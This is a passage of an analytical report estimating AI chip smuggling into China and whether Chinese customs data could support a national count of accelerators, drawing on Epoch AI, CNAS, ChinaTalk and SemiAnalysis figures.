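The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It follows *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. For 2024, Epoch AI puts the number of dealers at 38 to 150 and the chips each sold at 204 to 12,000. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, or 120,000 chips a year in total. A few very large dealers could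 push the total far above that. Epoch AI also adds roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate for both years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion method. This narrows the interval, which is reasonable only if their errors have different causes. But both methods rely heavily on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find, and both may count some of the same Supermicro servers, so the true uncertainty could be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

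Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
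| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total to end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's because Epoch estimates that more chips were smuggled and assumes they were more powerful. It puts the average chip smuggled in 2025 at 1.7 H100 equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.4, because it thinks more of them were B200s and B300s.

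The three estimates are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point and Epoch AI based its resale method on CNAS's. A single case can also change them substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro charges became public.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 domestic listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers might advertise the same servers, and some might advertise servers they would buy only after finding a customer.

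SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At 10 to 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, that is between 860,000 and 1.2 million chips, about twice Epoch AI's central count. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026 and much of the evidence for it is private.

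### How much customs would miss

Epoch AI writes that 300,000 H100-equivalents would be roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies a base of about 1.2 million. If traders smuggled in $S$ and declared none of it, the share missing from a count of lawful imports and domestic chips would be

$$\frac{S}{S + 1.2\text{ million}}$$

In the worst case, Beijing would miss 35% of the computing capacity in China at Epoch AI's median estimate, 19% at the bottom of its interval and 57% at the top.

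The gap is larger as a share of imports, which are all that customs records cover. ChinaTalk estimates lawful foreign purchases at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, including a small number of AMD chips. On that base, the missing share of imported capacity would be 39%, 59% or 78%.

All these percentages depend on the assumption that no smuggled chip ever appeared on a Chinese customs form, which is very unlikely. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, and a company that wanted to deduct the VAT on them had to declare them to customs. The court cases don't show how often traders did this, but trade statistics provide a partial answer.

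### Mirror statistics

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. The two figures rarely match because a server that leaves in December may arrive in January, import values usually include freight and insurance, and two customs services may classify the same machine under different codes.

The direction of a gap between two countries' trade figures can show which customs service was deceived. Suppose a trader sends a $400,000 server from Malaysia to China. If the trader hides it from Malaysian customs but declares it truthfully in China, China's import figure will be higher than Malaysia's export figure. If the trader declares it in Malaysia and then smuggles it into China, China's figure will be lower.

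*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese customs therefore received importers' declarations for more than $3 billion of servers that do not appear in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

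If these declared imports were smuggled AI servers, Chinese customs already has records of a substantial part of the smuggled total. In Epoch AI's entry for the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion corresponds to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, $3 billion is about 170,000, a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. The share of national capacity that customs would miss would fall from 35% to 26%. Some of the declarations may give a vague or false model, but customs would at least have a value, an importer and a destination to follow up.

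Ordinary server trade could explain part of the gap without anyone making a false declaration. Taiwan's Wiwynn assembles servers in Malaysia, and Supermicro's new capacity there could produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). If an ordinary server is built in Johor and sold through a Hong Kong distributor, Malaysia could record it as an export to Hong Kong, and China could record it as an import from Malaysia.

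Nanos and colleagues found a larger mismatch between Taiwan and China. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The researchers explain that Taiwan records exports by destination, while China records imports by origin, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. They treat the gap as proof of large-scale smuggling and call the public data "infallible". That is too strong, because the ratio covers every kind of indirect trade, including lawful sales of ordinary servers through Hong Kong.

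Customs records provide better evidence on prices. Dividing value by units gives $350,000 to $450,000 a server for the Indonesian and Malaysian trade, far above the price of an ordinary server and about right for one with eight Nvidia accelerators. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be some 27,500 servers and 220,000 accelerators, if every server were an AI machine. But the average price rose sharply only in 2026, so it is less informative about the $3 billion that Juniewicz found for the two years before.

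In 2025, press reports more often cited Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, which cover only the exporter's side of the trade. Taiwan sent Malaysia $2.74 billion of graphics processors in April 2025 and $6.45 billion in the first four months, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) took those figures from a Taiwanese news site, which had taken them from a post on X citing official data. They show that a great many chips went to Malaysia, but not whether the chips stayed there.

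The figures also depend on who compiles them. For March 2025, TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $2.40 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts them at $1.87 billion, though both cite Taiwan's trade agency. The gap of about $530 million, the price of roughly 1,500 AI servers, could come from a revision or a difference in categories.

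Malaysia had lawful uses for the hardware. Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, a report for The Economist, cites an estimate that data-centre capacity in Johor grew from 10 megawatts in early 2021 to more than 1,500 by 2024, including sites still planned or under construction. If a server costs $300,000 and draws ten kilowatts, the $6.45 billion would buy about 21,500 servers drawing 215 megawatts, which Johor could plausibly have absorbed. Buyers also had a reason to order early, because the US AI diffusion rule was due to take effect in May.

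Officials in Beijing have less need of such comparisons because they hold the declarations behind China's figures. They might still use the comparisons to look for undeclared imports. If Hong Kong recorded $2 billion of servers leaving for the mainland in a month, but mainland declarations showed only $1.5 billion arriving from Hong Kong, the other $500 million would be worth investigating. Officials would have to match records by place of shipment, because China's published totals group imports by origin.

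### From imports to holdings

A complete record of imports would still not be a count of the accelerators in China. Beijing would have to convert a yearly flow into a stock:

$$H_t = \sum_{s \le t} (D_s + U_s + P_s - X_s)(1-f)^{t-s}$$

Here $H_t$ is the country's capacity at the end of year $t$, in H100-equivalents. For each earlier year $s$, $D_s$ is accurately declared imports, $U_s$ is misdeclared and undeclared imports, $P_s$ is chips made in China, and $X_s$ is exports. $f$ is the share of chips that fail or are scrapped each year. Customs directly records only $D_s$ and whatever exporters declare.

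Domestic production is the largest addition. ChinaTalk estimates it at 904,000 H100-equivalents so far, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei. The government could ask manufacturers for their sales figures, but it would have to avoid counting some chips twice. CNAS lists both TSMC and China's SMIC as makers of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The chips TSMC made in Taiwan had to cross the border before Huawei could sell them as finished products, so they may also appear in the import records for processors.

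Chinese dealers may also have re-exported some accelerators. In November 2026, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong warehouses, though their offers don't prove that they delivered any. At least one company said its chips came from Malaysia. If those chips went through Hong Kong without entering the mainland, they were never part of mainland holdings, and Beijing should not subtract them.

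Customs records don't show how many imported chips have since failed. ChinaTalk's total also leaves out failures, which could matter most for the oldest hardware. It estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls. If 5% of them failed or were scrapped each year, roughly 45,000 would be gone after five years. Lawful purchases, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and domestic chips add up to about 2.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If those chips were eighteen months old on average and were lost at the same 5% rate, about 150,000 H100-equivalents would be out of use.

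Resale within the mainland does not change the national total, but Beijing would need sales invoices or reports from data centres to track it. A company that ships servers from Guizhou to Malaysia or Hong Kong should file an export declaration. Customs could then subtract those servers from the total, if the company declared them and someone can match them to earlier imports.

Even a perfect figure for holdings would leave out the chips that Chinese companies use abroad, which don't cross the mainland border. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies have remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the 2.8 million it thinks they can use in total. The estimate for remote access has a wide range, from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

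### Could Beijing build a usable count?

Even a count that isn't very accurate could be useful, because the public alternatives are so rough. ChinaTalk's author is confident in the 2.8 million figure only to within an order of magnitude. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese AI systems as lower bounds, partly because China discloses so little about them.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an explorer of AI chip imports that uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where the world's accelerators end up. It puts about 72% of the capacity since 2022 in the US and 10% in China, including the chips China makes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure counts chips by owner rather than location and excludes smuggled chips. Chinese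 officials could use the chip model, price and importer on each customs declaration, which Epoch AI could not.

Suppose officials searched the declarations for Nvidia model names, server models and unusually expensive "parts", and found half of the smuggled capacity. Based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled capacity and ChinaTalk's figures for lawful purchases and domestic chips, they would miss 16% of the national total. Across Epoch AI's interval, they would miss between 9% and 27%. An error of that size would hardly affect a decision about power supply or about whether to admit another 100,000 H200s.

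Other government records could reduce the uncertainty that customs records leave about national holdings. C4ADS searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips and servers, and Beijing could also search the ones that are not public. It could check the purchasing plans that companies submit with their applications, and use its audit powers to compare a sample of customs declarations with installed machines. US officials don't know where all the chips are either, and they have taken an interest in location verification, which means establishing where a chip physically is (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Beijing objected to tracking features when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, so it would probably prefer to rely on its own records.

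The strongest reason to doubt such a count is that lawful imports are mainly H20s, while smugglers have moved to the most powerful models. One B200 has as much computing capacity as about 17 H20s. If customs recorded every one of 1.5 million imported H20s but missed 100,000 smuggled B200s, it would count 94% of the chips but less than half of the computing capacity.

The assumption that officials could find half of the smuggled capacity may also be too generous. It is plausible for 2024 and 2025, but since January 2026 importers without permission have had to hide the H200, which counts as a full H100-equivalent. Nanos and colleagues' figures suggest that importers still declared many expensive servers in 2026, but officials can't tell from a high price which accelerators were inside.

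Errors in customs records would also accumulate. Customs might count an eight-chip server as one unit, miss a few thousand boards smuggled in vans, and not know how many A100s still work. Inspections could correct only some of these errors, because officers would probably lack a complete list of sites.

A rough count for the end of 2025 therefore looks feasible, especially for chips in large companies' data centres. A count for late 2026 would be harder to trust, particularly if it were in H100-equivalents rather than numbers of chips.

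### Whether anyone has tried

No public document or press report describes an attempt by Chinese customs to count the accelerators in the country. The reported review of old declarations in 2025 could have produced some of the data for a count, but the two people behind that report described a search for false declarations. The government's questions to companies about the H20 and the RTX Pro 5500 show that officials wanted to know about particular purchases, which is a much smaller task than a national count.

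Chinese officials publish totals for computing capacity. The industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate cites a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, linking to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration as the source.

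The comment doesn't specify the numerical precision of those operations. If they are 16-bit, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, and if they are 8-bit, about 800,000. The higher figure falls between ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.4 million for lawful purchases and domestic chips and the 2.0 million that includes Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. It could therefore include some smuggled chips or reflect different assumptions about Huawei's chips. Officials could have obtained either total by asking data centres what they had installed, without using customs declarations.
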